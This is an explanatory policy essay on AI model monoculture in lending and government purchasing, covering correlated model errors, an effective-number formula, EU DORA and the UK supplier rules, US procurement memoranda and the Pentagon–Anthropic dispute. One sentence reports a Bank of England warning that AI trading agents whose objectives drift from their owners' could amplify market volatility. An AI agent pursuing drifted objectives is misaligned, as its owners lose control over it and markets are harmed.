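# Concentration limits and diversity requirements as remedies for AI model monoculture

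## AI model monoculture and the remedies proposed for it

AI model monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same AI model, or on models that behave alike. The opposite is polyculture, where decision-makers use different algorithms for the same type of decision. The terms come from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose its whole harvest to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled monoculture mathematically in hiring and lending, and proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is the more accurate choice for each user alone.

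Four kinds of rules could affect AI model monoculture. Financial authorities supervise the technology companies that banks depend on. Governments buy AI from several developers at once (companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek). Competition authorities can act against a dominant company. In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman proposed a legal limit on the share of a sector's decisions that one algorithm may make. Only this proposal was designed from the start to address monoculture.

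### One flaw, five banks

Suppose five banks screen loan applications with software that reads an applicant's payslips and bank statements and recommends a decision. The banks bought the software separately, but it runs on the same developer's model at all five. The model wrongly treats irregular income as a sign of risk, which leads the banks to reject freelancers and seasonal workers who would have repaid.

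Suppose each of five banks wrongly refuses 10% of its creditworthy applicants, which would look like an ordinary error rate to any one bank. If the banks make their errors independently, a creditworthy person who applies to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1 to the fifth power) of being refused by all of them. If the banks share a model that gives the same answer every time, the chance is 1 in 10. Each bank is as accurate as before and the total number of wrong refusals is the same, but the refusals now fall on the same people.

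*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts a similar case from hiring. One firm after another rejected a job applicant named Kyle Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

The conditions for monoculture exist in banking, though the example goes somewhat beyond current practice. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of the financial firms surveyed had built internal workflows on outside foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own tasks), and 54% were at least piloting AI in credit risk modelling. The two figures may describe different systems. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, reports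 in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that banks use several types of model for credit scoring, including decision trees and neural networks, and that some build their own. Banks tend to use generative AI for tasks around the score, such as extracting figures from documents and drafting the text that supports a credit decision. Errors in those tasks could still affect the decision.

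Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture shuts more people out. They point out that with fixed numbers of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up jobless whether or not employers share an algorithm. If employers do share one, the next firm hires the previous firm's runner-up. They grant that candidates would benefit from facing different algorithms if every firm accepted anyone who scored above a set threshold, but they consider that unrealistic for jobs. Lending looks closer to that case, since a bank can usually make one more good loan without withdrawing another, at least until it runs short of capital. Rejection by every firm is therefore probably a greater concern in lending than in hiring.

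### Three harms that need different remedies

Dependence on one model can do damage in three ways, and discussions of "concentration risk" often run them together.

If the developer's systems go down, or a cyber-attack disables them, all five banks lose their loan screening at once. The harm depends on substitutability, meaning how easily a customer can replace one supplier with another. A supplier is any company that sells an organisation a technology service, and it may be reselling a developer's model. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the EU's financial stability watchdog, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) expect switching to be expensive for a firm whose AI supplier gets into trouble.

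One company can gain market power. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies try, and those that succeed can raise prices or dictate terms to customers who have no alternative. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT held over 60% of subscriptions to generative AI systems in 2025. Even if the model works perfectly, the banks may be harmed by paying too much for it.

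Many systems can also go wrong in the same way while running normally, as in the lending example. They may share a mistake, which is a wrong answer to a particular question, or a tendency that shows up across many situations, such as selling when prices fall. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England described a shared tendency in *Agents of change*, where she said that AI trading agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond alike to the same triggers, especially if their objectives have drifted from the ones their owners set. Each agent's behaviour might look tolerable by itself. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports a related finding from the European Central Bank, that a common technology can expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

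Herding in finance predates AI. Cecchetti and colleagues note that risk managers everywhere learned the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four companies supply more than half of the market for financial risk management systems. They expect AI to make herding worse.

The three harms can occur separately. Three developers of equal size, each with its own data centres, would protect customers against an outage and leave no company dominant, but their models might all misjudge the same freelancers. Conversely, three models that behave quite differently can all run on one cloud company's machines, so that a single power failure stops all three.

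Each family of remedies grew up around a particular harm:

- Supplier oversight deals with the stopped service. As Raconteur, a business publication, describes them, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets requirements for technology risk and outside suppliers, while the UK regime gives regulators direct oversight of companies whose disruption could hit many financial institutions at once. Such a company is a critical third party.
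- Buying from several developers also guards against a stopped service, and it gives the buyer some protection from market power, because a customer with a second contract can move its work when the first developer raises its price or changes its terms.
- Competition law addresses market power. Cecchetti and colleagues name it as the tool for overreliance on a few suppliers, but they warn that it is hard to apply where the technology itself pushes towards concentration.
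- A share limit addresses shared behaviour. Creel and Hellman, as Hedden and Raghavan report, would have the law forbid any single firm, or the algorithm it sells, from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending.

The legally binding remedies were mostly designed for the first two harms, though regulators also recognize the third. The FSB lists "homogeneous behaviours and correlated outcomes" as a risk separate from service disruption and supplier concentration. Cecchetti and colleagues also distinguish "model uniformity" from concentration. They think existing financial rules, suitably adjusted, can probably handle most of what AI brings, but that model uniformity and supplier concentration may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework. They also note that DORA aims at resilience and does not address systemic risks that the suppliers themselves create.

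### Supplier diversity and behavioural diversity

An organisation has supplier diversity when it uses services from more than one company. It has behavioural diversity when it uses models that respond differently to the same situation, especially when they are wrong. Most rules can directly target supplier diversity, but the third harm depends on how much behavioural diversity there is.

Using more than one AI supplier already seems common in finance. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models and 57% used Google's, so at least 33% used both. This may not have made their decisions more varied.

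Resale is the simplest way for a bank to end up with different suppliers but the same model. A bank may buy one product for reading documents and another for checking the result, from two companies that both run the same developer's model. The bank may not know this, since the FSB warns that suppliers sometimes change the model inside a product without adequate notice. In the lending example, both products would have the same flaw even though the bank's invoices show two suppliers.

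Separate developers can also build similar models, because they draw on overlapping data and use related methods. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of sharing components between decision-makers' systems. They found that shared training data reliably made outcomes more alike, so that the same individuals more often got the bad result from every decision-maker. Participants in a workshop held by Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, also said that similar training data compounds the risk of depending on few suppliers, because it makes correlated failures more likely. A company's name may therefore be a poor guide to how its model errs. In a test of 15 small language models on rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did not detect more similar errors among models from the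 same family than among models from different families.

Third, a rule that requires diversity inside each firm does not by itself produce diversity across the sector. If each of the five banks buys models from the same three developers and lets the models vote on every application, each bank has three suppliers and may well make better decisions than before. But all five apply the same combined procedure, so an applicant refused by one will be refused by the others. This problem is easier to miss because every bank is behaving sensibly. Hedden and Raghavan describe such a combination as a more sophisticated form of monoculture, and they rather favour it because it can match or beat the accuracy of the separate algorithms, if it can be made to work in practice.

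Behavioural diversity is also possible with a single supplier. In later work that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel's preferred remedy is for individual firms to introduce some randomness into their decisions, which five banks could do even if they all used the same model.

How much a second supplier helps depends partly on how monoculture is defined. Hedden and Raghavan define it as one algorithm making all decisions of a given type, so adding a second algorithm ends it, however similar the two are. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) uses a broader definition that includes reliance on similar datasets or models. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) define polyculture as a state in which decision-makers evaluate applicants independently, a demanding standard that buying from a second supplier is not enough to meet. The broader definition is more useful for judging remedies,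 because an applicant gains nothing from a second algorithm that makes the same decision as the first.

### The effective number of models

Statistics offers a way to express how much diversity a group of models contains. It starts from error correlation, which measures how far two models tend to be wrong on the same questions, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). The effective number of models is the number of independent models whose average would be as reliable as the average of the actual group. For N models it is

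N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

Suppose N models estimate the same quantity, their errors each have variance V, and every pair of errors has the same correlation. The variance of the sum of the errors has N terms of size V, one for each model, and N × (N − 1) terms of size correlation × V, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N squared gives the variance of the average, V/N × (1 + (N − 1) × correlation). An average of M independent models would have variance V/M. Setting the two variances equal and solving for M gives the formula, M = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation).

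For ten models with a correlation of 0, the denominator is 1 and the effective number is 10. With a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and the effective number is about 1.8.

| Error correlation | 2 models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of independent models can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation between them, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of AI judges. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit is 2, even if a regulator requires a hundred suppliers. Lowering the correlation among ten models from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the effective number far more than adding ninety models at 0.5.

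The formula comes from survey research, where neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a thousand interviews may carry only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied it to five language models that voted on software packages. The variance in the number of yes votes per package was about 3.1 times what it would have been for independent models. Dividing 5 by 3.1 gives an effective number of roughly 1.6 independent models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52.

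The formula describes the reliability of an average but does not give the chance that all the models fail at once, a limit that matters a good deal for policy. Two hypothetical groups of ten models illustrate this. In both, each model is wrong on 10% of questions and the correlation is 0.5, so the effective number is 1.8.

- In the first group, the ten models act as one on a random half of the questions and err independently on the rest. All ten are wrong together on 5% of questions.
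- In the second group, about 82% of questions are so easy that no model ever misses them. On the others each model has a 55% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest. All ten are wrong together on about 0.05% of questions.

The joint failure rate, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong, differs by a factor of about a hundred, but the effective number does not reflect this difference.

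Real models can score very differently on the two measures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%, so the joint failure rate was only 1.6%. The first result is discouraging for a bank that wants one dependable answer from several models, because the bank cannot know which model to believe. An applicant who can apply to several banks is better off, provided the banks use different models, because she needs only one of them to judge her correctly.

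Regulators can count suppliers, contracts and market shares, but measuring error correlation and joint failure requires giving the models the same questions and comparing their answers. None of the four families of remedies began with such a test, so for each of them it remains an open question whether a rule about suppliers changes how models behave.

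## The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and the UK regime for critical suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, is an EU law on how financial firms manage their technology. It has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other financial firms. It addresses dependence on suppliers by requiring each firm to examine a supplier's risks before signing a contract, and by having European authorities directly oversee critical third parties, the suppliers on which much of the sector depends. The UK has its own regime for overseeing such suppliers.

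The EU adopted DORA in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and the text mostly reflects worries about cloud computing and outsourced IT. Its wording is still broad enough to cover AI. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the articles) list software, data analytics and cloud computing among the services that DORA covers. A developer that sells a bank access to a model over the internet would seem to provide such a service.

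### What a firm must do before it signs

DORA makes supplier diversity optional. Under Article 6(9), a firm may draw up a "multi-vendor strategy" that shows its main dependencies and explains its mix of suppliers. The firm could use this strategy to explain why it buys everything from a single company.

Article 28 requires every firm to keep a register of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services and mark those that support a "critical or important function", which is roughly a function whose breakdown would seriously harm the firm's finances or interrupt its services. The firm must report its new contracts to its supervisor at least once a year and provide the whole register on request. Before signing a contract, it must assess the risks, including whether the contract would add to its "ICT concentration risk".

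Article 29 gives the details of that assessment. If the contract supports a critical or important function, the firm must consider whether it would lead to either of two situations:

- The firm depends on a supplier that it cannot easily replace.
- The firm has several such contracts with the same supplier, or with "closely connected" suppliers.

The firm must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different suppliers. If the supplier may subcontract work, the firm must also weigh the risks and assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the service.

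DORA sets no maximum share for any supplier, so a bank can complete the assessment Article 29 requires and still sign the contract. For example, a bank that already uses one developer's model to read loan documents may want the same model to draft credit decisions and screen payments for fraud. It must recognise that it would have three contracts with one supplier, and it must consider what a second developer would cost. If it concludes that a second model would be less accurate and too expensive to maintain, it has met the requirement. The assessment may change some banks' minds, and a supervisor can object if it is careless.

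The EU deliberately left out a cap. According to Recital 67, rigid caps might hinder business and restrict freedom of contract, so the legislators did not think strict limits appropriate "at this stage", which leaves room for a cap later. Financial law does cap other kinds of concentration. An EU bank's exposure to a single client may not normally exceed 25% of its core capital, and Cecchetti and colleagues list large exposure limits among the existing tools against systemic risk. A cap on suppliers would be harder to write because dependence on a model has no obvious unit, whereas a bank can add up its loans in euros. A regulator could count contracts, spending, decisions, or the functions that would stop if the model did, and each measure could rank a different supplier first.

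The exit plan in Article 28(8) may have more practical effect than the assessment. For every service that supports a critical or important function, the firm must identify an alternative, plan the move and test the plan. This makes providers easier to replace. But with AI, a bank could meet the duty by planning to move from one software company to another that uses the same developer's model. That plan would help if the first company went bankrupt, but not if the model went down.

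The definition of ICT concentration risk in Article 3(29) partly determines how far these duties cover shared behaviour. It covers dependence on one critical supplier, or on several related ones, whose unavailability, failure or "other type of shortfall" could stop a firm's critical functions, cause it large losses or endanger financial stability. A model that runs normally but gives bad answers might count as a shortfall. The definition would not cover a flaw shared by the models of two unrelated developers. On a strict reading, it also covers only suppliers that the authorities have formally named as critical, though the two tests in Article 29 apply to any supplier.

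### How a supplier becomes critical

Three European Supervisory Authorities jointly decide which suppliers are critical: the European Banking Authority, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). Article 31 gives them four criteria: how much damage a large failure would do, how important the firms that rely on the supplier are, how far those firms rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

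*Not every concentration is a risk* (Kocatepe, 2025), written for BaFin, the German financial regulator, describes the numerical thresholds for these criteria. The supplier must support critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms in each category, such as banks or insurers, and these customers must hold at least 10% of the category's assets. The authorities also look for systemically important customers, and one globally important bank is enough. At least 10% of the firms in each category must either have no alternative supplier with enough capacity or find it extremely difficult to move. The criteria apply whether a supplier serves firms directly or as another company's subcontractor.

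Popularity alone therefore does not put an AI developer on the list. Most firms in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models, but many may use them for drafting emails or summarising reports, and only services that support critical or important functions count. The developer must also be hard to replace. It is debatable whether today's leading developers are, since a bank can often connect its software to a rival's model fairly quickly but may then need months to retest everything built on the old one.

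In November 2025 the authorities named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), the list does not include specialist model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Overseers still have limited oversight of these developers' models, because many banks buy them through the cloud companies. An overseer examining a cloud company's service can ask about the subcontractors behind it, but has no power to inspect the developer directly.

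At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for critical third parties in future. Business Quarter reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime, but that the authorities have no timetable. A supplier can already apply for the status under Article 31(11), and the authorities must decide within six months. Kocatepe suggests that some suppliers might apply to help their reputation. If banks see the status as a mark of quality, more of them could choose the same few developers.

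### What the overseer can do

Each critical third party has a lead overseer, whichever of the three authorities supervises the customers with the most assets. The overseer examines the supplier's security, the continuity and quality of its services, its data centres, its subcontracting and how easily customers can move their data and applications elsewhere. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and issue recommendations, for example to change contract terms that create a single point of failure.

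Under DORA, a supplier that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on what it has done faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with yearly revenue of €10 billion, the maximum is about €274,000 a day and €50 million in total, or 0.5% of a year's revenue. The penalty does not apply to a supplier that cooperates with the inspection and then ignores the recommendations, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. This would be hard to do with a model that hundreds of firms rely on, because the order would cause the kind of interruption that DORA aims to prevent.

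Oversight is weaker still outside the EU, where the overseer can inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority doesn't object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, note that the list of 19 includes some companies' EU subsidiaries and that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Most leading AI developers are also outside the EU.

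For a sector that relies on one model, the overseer's power over portability is probably the most useful. If a developer had to make it easier for customers to leave, banks could recover faster from an outage and bargain harder over price. The overseer can also press a developer to run its service from separate data centres. But the overseer cannot tell a bank to choose a different model from its competitors, because its recommendations go to the supplier and concern how the supplier runs its business.

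### Supervisors on AI since late 2025

Supervisors have written a good deal about AI suppliers in the past year, mostly about cyber-attacks and outages. On 25 June 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU's financial stability watchdog, warned that the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026). The three European Supervisory Authorities' statement *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), issued on 31 July, warns that AI-enabled tools could quickly find and exploit weaknesses, attack infrastructure that many firms share, and take advantage of single points of failure.

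The authorities encourage firms to respond by preventing, detecting and managing cyber risk, but they create no new law. PostTrade 360's *ESAs press financial firms to get ahead of frontier AI’s cyber risks* reports that the authorities consider DORA and the EU's AI Act still fit for purpose. *Frontier AI and DORA*, an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, points out that the statement imposes no new obligations on AI suppliers. Goodwin still expects banks to ask these suppliers more detailed questions about subcontractors, cloud infrastructure and how their models fail.

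In the statement, the authorities say they want firms to keep a complete, current inventory of their IT, including AI components, and to assess the risks from dependencies among them. They included this for security, but it could also help to uncover monoculture. A bank with a thorough inventory would know which model runs inside each product it buys. Supervisors who collected such inventories from many banks could see how much of the sector relies on one model.

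Third parties caused a third of the ICT failures in the first annual report on incidents under DORA, published in 2026, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). Regulators also described IT risk as highly interconnected and international. The report supports DORA's focus on suppliers but offers little information about shared errors, because DORA's definition of an incident concerns damage to the security of a firm's systems. If a model wrongly marked down freelancers at five banks for a year while every system ran smoothly, the banks would probably have nothing to report.

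The ESRB's scientific advisers addressed shared behaviour more directly in a December 2025 report. In it, Cecchetti and colleagues rank eleven features of AI by how much they could add to systemic risk, putting difficulty of monitoring first, supplier concentration second and model uniformity third. They link both concentration and uniformity to four of the five sources of systemic risk they examine. Besides herding, they warn that discovering a malfunction in a widely used model can itself cause damage, as everyone abandons the positions it recommended.

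Their policy options include higher or differently calculated capital and liquidity requirements, stronger circuit breakers (rules that pause trading when prices move too fast), changes to the central banks' emergency lending, labels on financial products that use AI, and rules to make AI suppliers and users bear some of the risk they create. They also want supervisors to have better technology and more staff. They do not propose requiring a mix of suppliers or models. This may be partly because, as they note, AI suppliers are beyond the reach of the EU's macroprudential authorities (those responsible for the stability of the whole financial system), since the suppliers are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU.

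Most of these options would reduce the harm from similar behaviour without making the behaviour less similar. This is a reasonable approach for markets. A circuit breaker stops a wave of selling whether or not the sellers used the same model, so nobody has to work out in advance which models are alike. A bank with more capital can survive a larger shared loss. Neither measure helps a freelancer turned away by five banks, because her loss does not appear on any bank's balance sheet.

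The European Central Bank (ECB) came closer to recommending supplier diversity in a paper of 18 November 2026. *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*, an article in the Luxembourg business magazine Paperjam, reports that the ECB recommends that financial institutions map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers, plan fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, and monitor their models more closely. The paper describes how an IT outage or similar investment decisions could spread through the financial system. A fallback supplier mainly helps with the outage, because the bank keeps using its main model for everyday decisions until something goes wrong.

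Supervisors have also begun to ask which models banks use and where those models come from, which goes further than asking who sold them. In October 2026, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) cited Reuters as reporting that regulators were questioning banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyber-attacks.

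### BaFin's argument that concentration can be harmless

Kocatepe's article for BaFin presents the main case against worrying about concentration itself. If many banks use one supplier but could each replace it without much trouble, or do the work themselves, the supplier's failure would be a nuisance but not threaten the market. The danger comes from dependency, which exists when there is no real alternative or when switching would take too much time and money. For Kocatepe, even a supplier that served every financial firm in Europe would not be critical if many others could readily take over its work.

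Kocatepe also points to the cost of diversity. Systemically important firms often buy the same service from several suppliers to avoid lock-in. But a firm must monitor and integrate each additional supplier, and its security becomes harder to manage. For a small firm, this can use up the savings that led it to outsource. A rule requiring every firm to have two AI suppliers would therefore burden small banks most, though they probably contribute least to systemic risk. Kocatepe thinks a serious disruption at a large supplier would be exceptionally rare because large suppliers set themselves high standards.

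The argument that being able to switch suppliers matters more than having many of them is persuasive for outages. Five banks that share a model but have each tested a replacement may be safer than five that use different models and cannot switch. The argument also explains why DORA puts much more weight on exit plans than on the number of suppliers.

DORA's substitutability criterion works much less well for shared errors than for outages. An easily replaced model still gives all its customers the same wrong answers until they replace it, and they have no reason to do so while the service runs well and nobody has noticed the flaw. Ease of switching could also make monoculture more likely, because banks are less hesitant to adopt the most popular model if they know they can leave it. DORA would then treat a very widely used but easily replaced model as less of a concern than a specialised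 product with a tenth as many users. That ranking is sensible for the risk of an outage but wrong for the risk that thousands of decisions are mistaken in the same way.

BaFin recognises concentration at more than one level. Kocatepe observes that financial firms rely on a few large cloud companies and that other leading cloud providers run on those companies' systems. AI adds another such layer, since many software companies build on a few models.

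### The UK regime

The UK created its regime through the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury, the government's finance ministry, decides which suppliers are critical third parties, whereas in the EU the supervisors decide. The Treasury may name a supplier if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Act sets no threshold like the EU's 10%, but the Treasury has to consider how important the services are and how many and what kinds of firms depend on them.

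The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee the supplier. They can make rules for it, demand information, investigate and give it binding directions, a stronger power than the EU overseer's recommendations. They can also publicly censure a supplier that breaks the rules or restrict the services it sells to financial firms. DORA covers the firms' own duties in the same law, while the UK sets them out in separate rules on outsourcing and operational resilience.

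The first UK designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover four cloud companies. As in the EU, the authorities started with infrastructure and left out specialist AI developers. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has called for the regime to include AI firms. The legal test would allow this, at least for a developer whose outage would disrupt many banks at once. The test would be harder to apply to a model that keeps running but misleads its users, because the Act refers to failure or disruption in the supply of a service.

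A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA shows why the committee is concerned. It found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, meaning those that matter most to the firms that use them. The figure does not measure how concentrated this dependence is, since the AI could come from thirty developers or from three. According to Raconteur, participants in the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a discussion group with industry members, have also raised the concentration of AI providers and its effect on market stability.

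In January 2026, the EU and UK authorities signed a memorandum on cooperation in overseeing critical suppliers, Business Quarter reports. If both regimes come to cover AI developers, they will probably cover the same ones, and a shared view of who depends on those developers would help both sides. Neither regime limits how many firms may use a single developer.

### Two software companies and one model

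The resale of one developer's model is a good test of how much DORA's rules can detect. Suppose a bank buys two products for its loan department. Company A's product reads an applicant's payslips and bank statements and judges whether the income is reliable. Company B's product checks the same documents separately, and the bank refuses the loan only if both find the income unreliable. The bank hopes B will catch A's mistakes, but both companies send the documents to the same model from developer X.

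The bank's register lists its contracts with A and B. If the bank classes loan assessment as a critical or important function, each contract must state whether the company may subcontract that service, and the bank must weigh the risks of the subcontracting. The EU's standard template for the register has a section on supply chains, where the bank lists the subcontractors that such a service effectively depends on. Developer X should then appear twice, once behind each product, and an attentive risk manager would see that the second opinion comes from the same source as the first.

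It is less clear whether Article 29 obliges the bank to act on this. The article refers to several contracts with the same supplier or with closely connected ones. The bank has no contract with X, and A and B are connected only because they buy from the same developer. A careful bank would count the overlap anyway when it considers subcontracting. The European authorities are in a better position, because the criteria for naming critical third parties explicitly include indirect reliance. If five banks each bought from both A and B, the authorities could find X ten times in the five registers.

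The overlap can stay hidden in several ways. If the bank decides that the products do not support a critical or important function, it has no duty to trace the subcontractors. A software company may also replace the model inside its product, and it must tell the bank in advance only if the contract requires it or if the change could materially affect the agreed service. If A and B each run a copy of the same open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines, the developer provides no continuing service to either of them and is probably not a subcontractor under DORA. The register would then show no link between the two companies, although their products run on identical models.

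If the bank noticed the overlap and asked B to switch to a model from developer Y, the register would show two suppliers and two developers, and a supervisor would have little to criticise. But X and Y trained their models on much of the same data, and both models tend to wrongly treat irregular income as unreliable.

Some numbers make the difference visible. Let each product wrongly judge the income of 10% of creditworthy applicants to be unreliable. The share of creditworthy applicants whom both products get wrong, and whom the bank therefore refuses, is

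p² + correlation × p × (1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each product, here 0.1. The first term is the chance that two independent products both err. The second is what the correlation adds, because the correlation between two yes-or-no errors is the excess of joint errors over p² divided by p × (1 − p). With a correlation of 0.5 the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055.

| Models behind the two products | Developers visible in the register | Error correlation | Wrongly refused per 10,000 creditworthy applicants |
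|---|---|---|---|
| Developer X's model in both | X twice | 1 | 1,000 |
| The same open-weight model in both | Probably none | 1 | 1,000 |
| Models from X and Y that err alike | X and Y | 0.5 | 550 |
| Models from X and Y that err independently | X and Y | 0 | 100 |

The correlation of 1 assumes that both companies use the model in the same way. In practice, different instructions and settings would lower it somewhat.

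Replacing B's model cuts wrongful refusals from 1,000 to 550, even though the two models are similar. If the models erred independently, wrongful refusals would fall to 100. DORA's subcontracting rules give the bank a good chance of discovering the overlap in the first row of the table, but the register is identical in the last two rows.

The bank could tell those two apart with a fairly cheap test. Experienced staff could reassess 1,000 past applications from people with reliable incomes, and the bank could then run both products on them and count the applications that both got wrong. It should expect about 10 if the errors are independent and about 55 if the correlation is 0.5, and chance variation would rarely hide a difference that large. DORA requires firms to test their systems for security and resilience, such as whether a system withstands a simulated attack, but no provision requires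 a bank, a supplier or an overseer to compare the mistakes of two models.

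## The US government's purchases from several AI developers

A government can also shape the mix of AI models through its own purchases. In multi-vendor procurement, it buys the same kind of service from two or more companies at once so that it does not depend on any one of them. DORA makes a multi-vendor strategy optional for financial firms. US federal rules do not require one either, but federal agencies have bought AI from several developers in parallel since 2025.

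A second contract is of little use if an agency cannot move its work to the second supplier. For example, a benefits agency might summarise claims with developer X's model and have a smaller contract with developer Y. If X doubles its price, the agency can shift its claims to Y fairly quickly if it keeps its files in formats both can read, owns the instructions and test cases its staff have written, and reaches both models through a standard interface. Portability terms in the contracts secure these conditions. Other terms limit lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that a customer stays against its wishes. These terms may, for example, rule out minimum spending or require the supplier to help with the handover.

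### The federal rules on buying AI

The main federal rule is a memorandum known as M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued it in April 2025 to replace a memorandum from the Biden administration. It covers tenders that agencies open from 30 September 2025 onwards, and contracts that they renew after that date. OMB wants agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor", and gives instructions for each stage of a purchase:

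- Before the tender, agencies should look for new entrants as well as familiar suppliers, and use product demonstrations to spot lock-in early.
- In the tender, they should generally ask for proposals that reduce lock-in, for instance through portable data and models, clear licences and transparent prices.
- In the contract, they must include terms against lock-in where applicable. These can give the agency rights to code and models that the supplier produces under the contract.
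- When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should promptly work out with the supplier how to transfer its data.

These steps don't require an agency to use more than one developer, though they should make it easier to leave one. The memorandum also doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative, or AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. Many offices could therefore come to rely on the same model through ordinary software without signing a contract for AI.

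OMB has since added a second memorandum, M-26-04, on "unbiased AI principles". Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that it runs in parallel with the earlier rules. Suppliers must tell agencies how they built, trained and modified a language model, but OMB bars no particular model. M-25-22 remains in use, and the General Services Administration (GSA) aligned its own AI policy with both memoranda in March 2026 (GSA, 2026). GSA buys on behalf of other agencies, so its contract terms affect them too.

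In autumn 2026, GSA also issued a standard clause for AI contracts, effective from 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the main terms. The government may test a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. A contractor must report within seven days any material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate. This partly addresses the problem of suppliers quietly replacing the model inside a product. But a contractor apparently would not have to report a replacement that performs just as well, even if it left the agency with the same model in two supposedly separate products.

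These rules concern how each model behaves, not how much the models differ from each other. The GSA clause, for instance, requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to have every model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. It does not distinguish between two models that fall short on the same questions and two that fall short on different ones. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon gave its buyers guidance in October on the same White House aims of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

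M-25-22 gives agencies most of what they would need to measure error correlation. When agencies run independent evaluations, OMB requires them to use their own test data, which should resemble the data the system will handle in use and stay hidden from the supplier. An agency that ran two models on the same test could count their shared mistakes with little extra work, but OMB asks agencies only to assess whether each system is fit for purpose.

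### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed parallel agreements with four AI developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Within a year it was trying to remove one of the developers. Much of what is known about the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

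In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that his department had many other suppliers. He was using the bargaining power that parallel contracts are supposed to provide. But he also threatened to use a law that could compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which suggests the other suppliers' models were not perfect substitutes.

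Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving those that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

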